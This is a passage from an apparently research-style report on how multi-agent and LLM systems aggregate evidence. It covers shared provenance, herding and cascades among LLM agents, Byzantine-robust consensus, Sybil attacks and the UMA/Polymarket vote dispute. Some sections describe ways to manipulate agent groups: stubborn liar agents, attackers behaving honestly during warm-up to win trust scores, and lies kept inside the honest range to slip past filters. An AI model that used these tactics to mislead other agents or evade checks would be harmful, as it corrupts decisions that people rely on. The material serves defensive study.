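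Across 300 companies with one memo each, the naive aggregator's coverage fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32. With 32 reports, its typical error was more than five times its stated error, because the extra reports had greatly reduced the stated error but hardly improved accuracy. The provenance-aware aggregator's coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

Bara tested whether large numbers of reports are a problem in themselves by holding the number of reports at 16 and varying the number of memos behind them. When all 16 came from one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the naive aggregator and 0.860 for the provenance-aware one. When each report had its own memo, coverage was 0.927 for both. The naive aggregator did badly only when its assumption of independence was false, so shared ancestry caused the damage, not the number of reports.

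Shared reading errors explain most of the provenance-aware aggregator's remaining shortfall. If the model's errors had been independent across readings, averaging 32 readings would have cut the variance from 7,627 to 2,678. It actually fell from 9,177 to 7,510. With γ = 0.719 in the formula, coverage rose to between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. The estimate of γ came from a separate set of 100 companies, so it was not tuned to the results it was meant to explain. This reduces the concern that Bara decided to test the correction only after the simpler formula had fallen short.

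The experiment confirms the theory for one small model and one kind of document. The value of γ in particular may not carry over to other models, because a model that is better at arithmetic would make fewer errors and perhaps different ones. Bara considered a larger model, but its interface did not allow the random variation between answers that the study needed. The agents never read one another's reports, so the study did not test what happens when a claim passes from agent to agent.

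### Wording is a poor guide to ancestry

Many systems try to remove copies by grouping texts that look alike. Bara tested one such filter. It converted each report's explanation into a list of numbers, grouped explanations with similar lists and counted each group as one source. Each of 200 companies had four reports, based either on one memo or on four. A program then replaced the explanations with standard text, worded either alike or differently. The revenue estimates stayed the same.

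Changing the wording shifted the filter's count of sources by 1.425 on average, while changing the true number of memos from one to four shifted it by 0.040, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the four reports came from one memo, varied wording alone reduced the coverage of the resulting intervals by 12.5 percentage points. At every threshold, the filter either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or split at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

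The test was harsh, because no filter could have traced a report's origin from replacement text that contained nothing specific to any memo. The result shows that wording can badly mislead such a filter, but not how often real reports contain usable clues about their origin.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 real English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the archive, including many matching articles. Wire stories were the most common cause, followed by newspapers with the same owner. The researchers' detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, such as those missing a first line or agency credit, but none of 600 articles that three language models had rewritten in new words.

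A different clue worked better on those rewrites. An independent report usually mentions people, places or organizations that the earlier report did not, and a rewrite usually does not. A test based on this difference separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it detected only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source. Text does contain evidence of ancestry, as Bara also accepts, but that evidence is not dependable enough to build a safeguard on, especially if an attacker knows which clue the safeguard uses.

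### How language models treat copies

A language model that reads several reports might be more careful than the naive aggregator in Bara's study, which was a formula. Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had little evidence besides the reports they were shown. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.

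| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they are reprints of one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note but overcorrected. It had accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, and three reprints of one story are worth as much as one report, so its acceptance rate with the note should have returned to about 64%. More copies did not always make the models more likely to accept a claim. Llama 3.2 accepted only 44% of the claims when given ten identical reports.

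These models are old, and some newer ones do much better. Shao and colleagues gave models six yes-or-no reports from two sources and told them exactly how reliable the reports were and how closely those from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted dependent reports. When three reports from one source were fully dependent, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one.

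A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. This helped Haiku when a source's reports were pure copies, but it hurt when the reports shared a source label and erred independently. In that case, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction faithfully and discarded good evidence, which raised the expected Brier score by 0.044 from 0.133. The instruction is right only when the extra reports add no information, as with verbatim copies.

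In these tests, the strongest models could do the arithmetic when told how the reports were related. An agent on the open web rarely has that information. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures with a rough verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched the correct probability in only 319 of 998 cases, down from all 998. As the impossibility result would suggest, the model did worse without the facts that determine the answer.

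Even models that identify two reports as having the same source do not always take this into account. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) compared cases in which two speakers passed on the same observation with cases in which each had a separate one. The difference shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 percentage points in one set of scenarios, but by less than one point in another set where source reliability and evidence quality also varied. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a similar problem in medicine, where a model may correctly identify two reports as coming from one clinical trial and still count the second as independent evidence.

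### The limits of provenance

If the aggregator cannot infer the reports' ancestry from the reports themselves, it needs another source for it. A provenance record is the obvious candidate, but Bara lists several things provenance cannot do.

A record of ancestry can establish that two reports came from the same memo, but the aggregator still needs an estimate of ρ, which is how much their errors have in common. The provenance-aware aggregator had a perfect record of ancestry, but its coverage still fell to 0.850 until the formula allowed for shared reading errors.

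Reports with separate recorded origins may not be independent either. Two surveys may have sampled the same unusual group of people, and two analysts may have spoken to the same unnamed insider. A record of origins can prove that two reports are related, but it cannot rule out a connection that nobody wrote down. Metales and colleagues reach a similar limit when they consider attackers. If outlets agree on a lie and then each write their own story, there is no copying to detect, and the study offers no defence against this.

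An authentic origin is also weak evidence that a claim is true. In 2013, a provenance record would have traced the false report of explosions at the White House to the Associated Press's real account. Signed news feeds have the same weakness, since a signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the story is true. An attacker may also be able to create many original documents with separate provenance records, much as a Sybil attacker creates accounts. In that case, provenance helps only if new evidence roots are hard or expensive to create.

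Finally, the record may be false. Once an aggregator gives independent evidence more weight, everyone who supplies evidence has a reason to hide a shared origin. It is unclear how easily an unverified label would fool a language model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when the claim is unverified. But when Metales and colleagues attached a false note saying that identical reports were independent, none of the four models they tested became significantly more likely to believe the reports.

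Honest sources can also have good reasons for secrecy. A journalist may want to prove that two reports rest on different informants without naming either. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that two reports share no recorded root, without revealing the roots, but leaves their design to future work. Such proofs could not rule out a shared root that nobody had recorded.

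## How influence spreads between agents, and aggregation rules that limit it

In Bara's experiment, 32 agents read the same memo but never saw one another's estimates. Agents that can see others' choices may all repeat an error that most would have avoided alone, even if each reasons correctly.

### Information cascades

Two papers from 1992 explained how this happens: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In both, people act in turn and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

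Suppose five agents decide one after another whether to sell a share. Each wants to sell if the company is about to lose its largest customer. The odds of this start even, and each agent has its own piece of evidence, which is right 70% of the time. An agent at exactly even odds follows its own evidence. The customer is staying, but the first two agents have misleading evidence.

| Agent | Own evidence | What earlier choices reveal | Probability that the customer leaves | Choice |
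|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaving | Nothing | 70% | Sell |
| 2 | Leaving | One "leaving" | 84% | Sell |
| 3 | Staying | Two "leaving" | 70% | Sell |
| 4 | Staying | Two "leaving" | 70% | Sell |
| 5 | Staying | Two "leaving" | 70% | Sell |

The third agent has correct evidence, but it infers from the two sales that two agents had opposing evidence. It would have sold whatever its own evidence was, so its sale gives the fourth agent no new information and is an epistemic Sybil. The fourth agent and everyone after it are therefore in the same position as the third. If the five had pooled their evidence, they would have had three pieces against two and put the probability at 30%.

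With evidence of this quality, a herd eventually forms, and the chance that it is wrong is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%, no matter how many agents join. An attacker who places the first two orders can start a herd if later agents assume those orders are honest.

Such a herd is also easy to stop if its members understand that it rests on only two pieces of evidence. One public report against the herd, as strong as an agent's own evidence, brings the next agent whose evidence contradicts the herd back to even odds, and that agent then follows its own evidence. But an agent that counts every sale as fresh evidence becomes more confident as the herd grows. If it were fifth in line, it would put the probability that the herd is right at 93% even if its own evidence pointed the other way, and a single contrary report would not change its choice.

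### Herding among language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for herding among 168,480 agents running on 13 models. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Another 16 groups, each with 720 agents, saw a running count of each song's recommendations, and half of these groups saw the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

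The counts changed every model's recommendations. When songs were listed in random order, groups that saw the counts moved, on average, about nine times as far from independent judgment as people had in Music Lab. The ratio was about four when popular songs came first. In the popularity-ordered groups, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models.

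In 15 of the 16 human Music Lab groups with visible counts, later choices were closer to independent taste than earlier ones. The agents' choices showed no consistent movement toward or away from it. Choosing between songs has no correct answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. The comparison with people is also loose, because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics.

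Models with higher scores on a general benchmark herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding when popular songs were listed first. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors, because later agents repeated the first agent's decision. Both findings may hold, since a model can be large without being among the most capable. High agreement is weak evidence of copying, because agents running the same model often agree without seeing one another's answers.

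### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

An agent in a cascade makes one choice and is finished, but agents that work together usually exchange views over several rounds. Friedkin and Johnsen proposed a model of such discussions among people in 1990. In each round, every agent mixes its starting view with the views that its neighbours now hold:

new view = γ × starting view + (1 − γ) × weighted average of current views.

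The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's attachment to its starting view. (The full model has a separate weight for the agent's own latest view. In the example below, that view is simply part of the average.)

Suppose nine honest agents start at 0 and one liar stays at 1. Each honest agent gives all ten views equal weight. The nine always hold the same view, x, because they start alike and follow the same rule. Without any attachment,

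new x = 0.9x + 0.1.

The view rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19 and 0.27. It reaches 0.65 after ten rounds and keeps approaching 1, the only value at which it can settle. With an attachment of 0.2,

new x = 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1) = 0.72x + 0.08,

which settles at 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29. The table gives the final view for other values, and for a group with 19 honest agents.

| Attachment (γ) | Nine honest agents, one liar | Nineteen honest agents, one liar |
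|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Adding honest agents reduces the liar's final influence only if those agents have some attachment to their starting views. Otherwise, they only delay the liar's takeover. But attachment also keeps agents from fully correcting their own mistakes. If the lone agent were right and the other nine wrong, an attachment of 0.2 would still leave the nine at 0.29.

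### One stubborn agent and a trust score

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave this way. Groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and in each round every agent stated a probability for each answer. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The agents never saw the Friedkin–Johnsen formula, which the researchers fitted to the stated probabilities afterwards.

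For six models and two sets of questions, the formula explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' views. When the researchers fitted it to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, it still explained 77% to 97%. That is a weaker test than it looks, because views usually settle within ten rounds, and a forecast of no further change might have done well too. Better support comes from the model's prediction about position. It implies that a liar in the centre of a star-shaped network, through whom all messages pass, has more influence than one in a fully connected group, and that a liar at the edge of the star has the least. The average attack success rates were 65%, 33% and 24%, in that order. (The rate here is the share of initially correct honest agents who ended up with a wrong answer, on questions the group got right when no attacker was present.)

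As a defence, the researchers gave each agent a trust score. The system's owner asked ten warm-up questions with known answers, scored each agent on its answers before any discussion, and displayed the score beside that agent's messages. The other agents had instructions to give more weight to trusted speakers. The table shows attack success rates for this defence and for a version that also updated the scores using a random fifth of the later questions.

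| Model | No defence | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker honest during warm-up | Updated scores, attacker honest during warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores worked well against an attacker who lied from the start. They were much worse than no defence against one who answered the warm-up questions honestly, because the other agents were then told to believe the attacker. Updating the scores undid most of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence.

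Updating also requires a steady supply of questions with known answers, and forecasting agents may wait months for an outcome. An attacker who cares about a single decision could answer everything else honestly, and Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that stopping such selective attacks may require more advanced defences.

### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Trust scores require the aggregator to know something about each agent. Statisticians have developed rules that limit the influence of liars without identifying them.

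Suppose seven honest agents forecast a company's sales, in millions, as 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13. The mean and the median, or middle value, are both 11. Then some liars join, and all of them forecast 90. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the lowest and highest values, here three of each, and averages the rest.

| Liars | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11 |
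| 3 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 6 | 47.5 | 45.4 | 13 |
| 8 | 53.1 | 55.3 | 90 |

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted inputs at which liars can push its output to any value they like. It is zero for the mean, because a single liar can move the mean anywhere by reporting an extreme enough number. For a trimmed mean, it is the share removed from each end. The median has a breakdown point of one half, so it takes eight liars among 15 forecasters to control it. No rule can do better if it treats all forecasts alike and its output shifts by the same amount whenever all the forecasts do.

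Below the breakdown point, liars still have some influence. Six of them moved the median from 11 to 13, the highest honest forecast. The damage depends on how much the honest agents disagree. If their forecasts had ranged from 2 to 40, six liars could have moved the median to 40. Liars gain nothing by exaggerating, since three who say 13 move the median to 12, just as three who say 90 do. The liars who say 13 are also much harder to spot.

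When everyone is honest and errors follow a normal distribution, the median of 100 independent forecasts is only about as accurate as the mean of 64. The mean is also less fragile for probabilities than its breakdown point suggests, because one liar among ten can shift an average probability by at most 10 percentage points.

When each output consists of several numbers, an aggregator can use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, used it to choose among answers to exam questions. Evaluator agents scored each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, and the answer with the best geometric median won. In one case with eight honest evaluators, Jo and Park added dishonest ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the honest answers. The system chose a correct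 answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but it chose the bad answer with seven, even though they were still a minority.

This can happen despite a breakdown point of one half, which guarantees only that a minority can't push the result arbitrarily far. Restricting scores to between 0 and 20 already limits how far the result can move. The geometric median probably fails here because each evaluator pulls it towards their own scores with equal force. Seven evaluators who submit identical false scores all pull in one direction, while eight honest evaluators who disagree pull in different directions and partly cancel each other out.

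An ordinary median of the total scores would have kept the bad answer from winning. In Jo and Park's published scores, no honest evaluator gave the bad answer more than 39 out of 100 or the winning honest answer less than 66. With seven liars among 15 evaluators, the medians would have been 39 and 66.

All these rules count reports and ignore where they came from. If eight of 15 honest forecasters believe the same false headline, they distort the median as much as eight liars would. A median of forecasts based on different retrieved articles has the same weakness when the articles trace back to the same source. An operator who can open many accounts can also create a majority.

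### Agreement without a central aggregator

Taking the median of 15 forecasts requires someone to collect all 15. In a network without a centre, each agent must work out the group's answer from the messages it receives, and a Byzantine agent can send conflicting messages to different agents.

Suppose A, B and C must agree on whether to sell. C tells A to sell and tells B to hold, and B honestly reports to A that C said hold. A now has two conflicting accounts and no way to know whether C told two stories or B is lying about C. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that more rounds of messages do not solve this problem. Guaranteed agreement among N agents, of whom B are Byzantine, requires

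N ≥ 3B + 1,

so more than two thirds must be honest. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit if messages arrive within a known time, because B can then show A what C actually wrote.

The bound applies when every agent can talk to every other. In larger networks, agents usually hear only from their neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a rule for this case, called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). In each round, every agent discards the F highest of its neighbours' values that are above its own and the F lowest of those that are below. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages the remaining values with its own to get its new value.

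Filtering can prevent agreement even when no agent lies. Suppose there are two groups of five agents. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group, but only one link connects the groups. One group starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and F is 1. The two agents at the ends of the connecting link each discard the only value that comes from the other group, so the groups never agree.

LeBlanc and colleagues therefore defined a measure of connectivity called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. They proved that W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement, within the range of their starting values, if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F dishonest neighbours. The network made up of two groups of five is only 1-robust, but it would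 have to be 3-robust to meet this condition for F = 1.

The theorem guarantees that the honest agents will agree on a value within the range of their starting values, but not that this value is correct. If every honest agent starts from the same false report, they will all agree on it.

### Filters for language-model agents

Language models often fail to agree even when none of them is dishonest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on any one of the whole numbers they had started with. Of 600 runs without a dishonest agent, 41.6% succeeded. The larger of two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, the smaller in 15.8%. Mentioning that dishonest agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When dishonest agents were present, they mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to a bad value.

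Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, applied a classical filter to agents running a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Fifteen honest agents again had to agree on a number between 0 and 50, while dishonest agents pushed towards both ends of the range. Before each honest agent chose its next number, software removed as many of the lowest and highest proposals as there were dishonest agents. In one set of ten trials with two dishonest agents, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100%. With four, the rate rose from 30% to 100%.

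The filter kept working even with more than seven liars, when the two-thirds condition no longer held. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that some strategy can defeat the agents. These liars did not know about the filter and chose extreme numbers, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer attacker could stay inside the honest range. On a second network, where not every agent could hear every other, the filter helped little because the agents already agreed in most runs.

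The experiment also doesn't show what the language model contributes. Ordinary software could have computed the median of the proposals and returned it to every agent. When the result is a single number, a designer can use such software for the final step instead of the model.

Answers in words have no highest or lowest value to remove, so in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) ranked them by quality instead. Each agent scores its own answer and those of its neighbours, discards up to F of the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. They compared this with an earlier method that relies on each agent's self-reported confidence, using dishonest agents that gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence.

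| Task and strong model | Strong agents before discussion | After, with self-reported confidence | After, with the receiver's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| Commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| HMMT-25 competition mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The figures are for networks in which every agent receives signals from every other. The first two tasks had four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar, and the third had four strong agents and three liars. Most of the difference arises because a liar can choose the confidence it reports but can't directly set the score that another agent gives it.

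On HMMT-25, however, the strong agents would have done best without discussion. Discussion mainly helped the weak agents, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. Six rounds of discussion among seven agents take 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which ensures that every agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer and that the filter does not split the network. This condition is weaker than the (2F + 1)-robustness required by the theorem on W-MSR. With F set to 3, their seven-agent networks met the weaker condition but could not have met the stronger one, so the theorem does not cover them.

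The method also works best when an agent can check an answer by following the reasoning, but a trading agent that reads about a chief executive's arrest has no calculation to check.

### Variable answers and an unknown number of liars

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) raises two objections to using classical agreement rules for language models. Honest models give varying answers to the same question, and the number of dishonest agents is unknown and may change over time. The survey credits Jo and Park with a proof of this gap between the classical rules and language models, but their paper contains none. The objections are still serious, and experiments have tested both.

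In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest answers vary. Their agents judged claims and explained their verdicts. Software turned each explanation into a list of numbers and measured its angle from the centre of the group, so that similar explanations would lie at small angles. A filter accepted explanations within 37 degrees of the centre. A tenth of the honest explanations lay beyond 57 degrees. Dishonest explanations that kept the honest verdict but falsified the reasoning typically lay between 33 and 49 degrees, and 90% of the most evasive ones passed the filter.

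Liars can hide in that spread, just as they can say 13 when honest forecasts run from 9 to 13. A distance cut-off can't help when honest answers differ from one another more than the lies differ from them. When Xu and colleagues required a stricter answer format, the spread of honest answers shrank to about a twentieth of its previous size while the attacks stayed as far away as before, so distance became informative again. Designers can therefore answer much of the first objection by having agents report numbers or fill in fixed fields, at least for questions that allow it.

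The same study shows how a protocol can meet the classical condition and still fail. In a group of ten, the eight honest agents split 5 to 3 over whether there was enough evidence for a claim. The two dishonest agents joined the minority, which tied the vote at 5 to 5. The protocol's published rule for ties favoured that side, so the system certified the verdict that most honest agents had rejected. A fifth of the agents were dishonest, well within the one-third limit. The researchers fixed the fault by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

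Not knowing the number of liars matters most for rules that need an estimate of it. If an aggregator expects two liars among the ten forecasts above and trims two values from each end, a third liar's forecast stays in and raises the trimmed mean from 12 to 24.7. Overestimating seems safer. Anand and Pappas set their filter for six liars when there were none, two or four, and the agents agreed in all ten trials for each number. The median takes this furthest by trimming everything except the middle, so it only needs to assume that liars are a minority.

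But those agents only had to agree on a number, whatever it was. When there is a correct answer, heavy trimming can discard the only agent that has it. On 7 April 2025, ForexLive warned that the source of the tariff headline was unclear while other outlets and accounts were repeating it. An aggregator that trimmed outliers would have discarded ForexLive's warning and kept the repeated headline.

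## Sybil attacks by one operator with many identities

A median of 15 forecasts counts accounts rather than people, so one person who opens eight of the accounts can set the result alone. Any rule that relies on an honest majority has this weakness. A designer who uses such a rule must therefore limit either how many accounts an operator can hold or how much influence the extra accounts add.

### Douceur's argument

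Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a computer on an open network can ever verify that two unknown participants are run by different operators. The paper helps the defender by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can forge another participant's signature. Even so, the computer receives only messages, and one operator can sign them with any number of different keys.

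If the computer trusts no authority, it can test strangers itself by setting tasks that one operator could not complete alone, such as a separate puzzle for each stranger, all due within a minute. Douceur proved that such tests have two limits. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an operator with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. The computer must also test everyone at the same moment, or the operator can use the same machine to solve one puzzle after another and add identities without limit.

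The computer can also accept newcomers for whom existing members vouch. If ten members must vouch for each newcomer, an operator who gets ten identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Vouching can also fail when members test newcomers at different times. If 1,000 honest members do this, an operator with a single weak computer can show one name to the first ten, another to the next ten and so on, and end up with 100 accepted identities.

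Douceur concluded that under realistic conditions, Sybil attacks are always possible in a large system without a central authority. The honest members of such a system have no reliable way to tell whether it is under attack.

### What happens to an honest majority

An operator with 101 accounts controls the median against 100 honest agents. Fifty accounts are enough to prevent guaranteed agreement, which requires more than two-thirds of agents to be honest. Recruiting another 100 honest agents raises these numbers to 201 and 100, which is little help if accounts are free.

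Under Douceur's general formula, if each dishonest operator can hold g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of dishonest identities tolerates only a share φ/g of dishonest operators. With φ at one third and g at ten, the limit is one operator in 30. The exact limit is slightly higher, one in 21, because the false identities also increase the total. If 20 honest operators have one identity each and one dishonest operator has ten, a third of the 30 identities are dishonest.

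The theorems about medians and agreement remain correct, but they assume a limit on the number of liars, and a designer cannot check that limit by counting accounts.

### Identity checks and the owners behind Moltbook

The most direct defence is an authority that checks people's identities. If it is honest and hard to fool, it can stop one person from registering as 100 people. Douceur warned that some systems depend on such an authority without saying so explicitly. For example, one storage network identified its members by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy change to the addressing system would have undermined the network's protection.

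Even a perfect check on people doesn't stop one person from running many AI agents, as happened in early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The security firm Wiz found a key in the site's public code that gave access to the whole database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could have added millions more agents with a simple script. Later that week, the number of registered agents passed 1.6 million, according to Fortune (2026).

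The average of 88 accounts per owner is weak evidence of how many a typical owner had, because a few owners with scripts may have registered most of them. It also doesn't prove an attack, since Moltbook was built for agents and a person may have good reasons to run several. But if the agents had voted on whether a news story was true, one owner could have gained about half the votes by registering another 1.5 million accounts.

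Proof that every owner is a unique human would have confirmed at most 17,000 people. It would not have limited the number of agents, because one person can start as many copies of an agent as they can pay for. Such proof is useful only if the system links each agent to its owner and counts owners instead of agents. For example, the system could give each owner one vote and divide it among that owner's agents, so that extra agents add no influence.

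People could still rent out their identities, and a company could register agents under its employees' names. The link between agent and owner also has to be secure. Wiz's researcher obtained credentials that would have let him post as any agent on Moltbook, and the site had no way to check whether a post came from an agent or a person. Counting owners would also do nothing about monoculture.

The technical standards for linking agents to owners are still immature. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, counted 13 proposed standards on the Ethereum blockchain that deal directly with AI agents, of which only two were final. (Developers often use drafts in working products, so an unfinished standard is not necessarily an unused one.)

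### A price for each identity

A system that cannot check who people are can require money or effort for each account. The computer scientist Traupman describes systems that charge for an account, require a computation or ask the user to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. On a network of AI agents, an effective CAPTCHA would also keep out the members. Requiring a computation at registration has the weakness that Douceur identified, which is that an operator can do the computations for many accounts one after another on the same machine.

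Charging for each account works better, since nobody can spend the same $10 twice. At $10 per account, outvoting 100 honest agents would cost $1,010. That is enough protection if an attacker stands to gain a few hundred dollars, but not if millions depend on the result. Raising the cost of that attack to $7 million would require a price of about $69,000 per account, which honest participants would also have to pay.

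A refundable deposit is easier on honest participants, but if attackers also get their money back, an attack costs them little more than the temporary use of it. A deposit therefore deters lying only if someone can later establish who lied and confiscate their money. That may be possible for a forecast with a clear outcome, but it is much harder when participants disagree about what happened.

### Votes weighted by tokens, and the UMA dispute

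Stake-weighted voting removes the benefit of extra accounts. Each account's vote counts in proportion to the money or digital tokens it holds, so a holder with 5 million tokens has the same influence through one account as through 1,000. The system requires no identity checks, but anyone rich enough can buy influence.

The prediction market Polymarket uses this method to settle disputes. Someone has to decide how each event turned out before its contracts can pay. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a $750 bond, according to CoinGlass' *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution*. If another user contests the answer, holders of a token called UMA vote on it.

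In March 2025, the voters settled a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump. They settled it as "yes", although the two sides had not reached an agreement. One holder had reportedly cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, through three accounts. CoinGlass attributes this claim to a pseudonymous user, and ForkLog (2025) attributes it to the journalist Colin Wu, who cited a statement on the chat service Discord.

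The three accounts gave the holder no extra weight, though they may have hidden that a single person was behind them. If a simple majority decided the question, the holder, with a quarter of the votes, still needed more than a third of the remaining votes.

UMA's rules may make such support easier to find. *Strange Judges*, an article on the voting system, explains that voters in the minority are penalized. The penalty is meant to reward accuracy, on the assumption that most people will vote for the truth. But a voter who expects a large holder to carry the vote for a false answer loses money by voting honestly. Barron's (2026) found that in a later dispute, over a market about Trump and Xi Jinping, prices seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "yes" on Discord.

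Polymarket called the attack on the mineral-deal vote unprecedented. It acknowledged that the result had gone against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*. UMA had faced complaints about disputed markets before. Responding to earlier claims, its chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that UMA took extra care in scrutinising prediction markets.

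Disputes have since become more common. According to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain data, reported in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half of the voting power. A separate Bloomberg analysis counted 230 contested contracts in April alone, with more than $1 billion in trading volume (Briefs, 2026). In June, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck in a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina, 2026).

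Many voters also bet on the markets they settle. The *Journal* linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a direct financial stake in about one dispute in five. Barron's found voters with active bets in 36 of 50 randomly chosen disputes, a much higher share, perhaps because the two analyses linked wallets differently or covered different kinds of disputes. In all 36, the voters with bets voted for the outcome that would pay them. That doesn't prove dishonesty, because people may bet on what they believe and then vote for it, but even then the vote is not an independent check on the market.

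Polymarket's website describes UMA holders as an "impartial arbiter", according to Barron's. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said improvements are coming. A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks expelled over allegations of manipulation, defended voting on one's own bets. Scout told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". A person with money at stake does have a reason to study the details, but also has a reason to vote for the wrong answer.

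Polymarket's competitor Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, settles disputes itself. Its users have to trust Kalshi, but they know whom to hold responsible.

The UMA votes also affect agents that never trade on Polymarket. If traders expect a few large wallets to decide a dispute, the price reflects how they expect those wallets to vote, and an agent that reads it as the probability of the event may be badly misled. If a vote got the outcome wrong, a developer who used the official outcomes to score forecasting agents would mark down those that had been right. Outside prediction markets, some blockchains choose their operators by token vote, and Xia and colleagues describe the risk of a takeover there as well known.

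### Reputation that new accounts must earn

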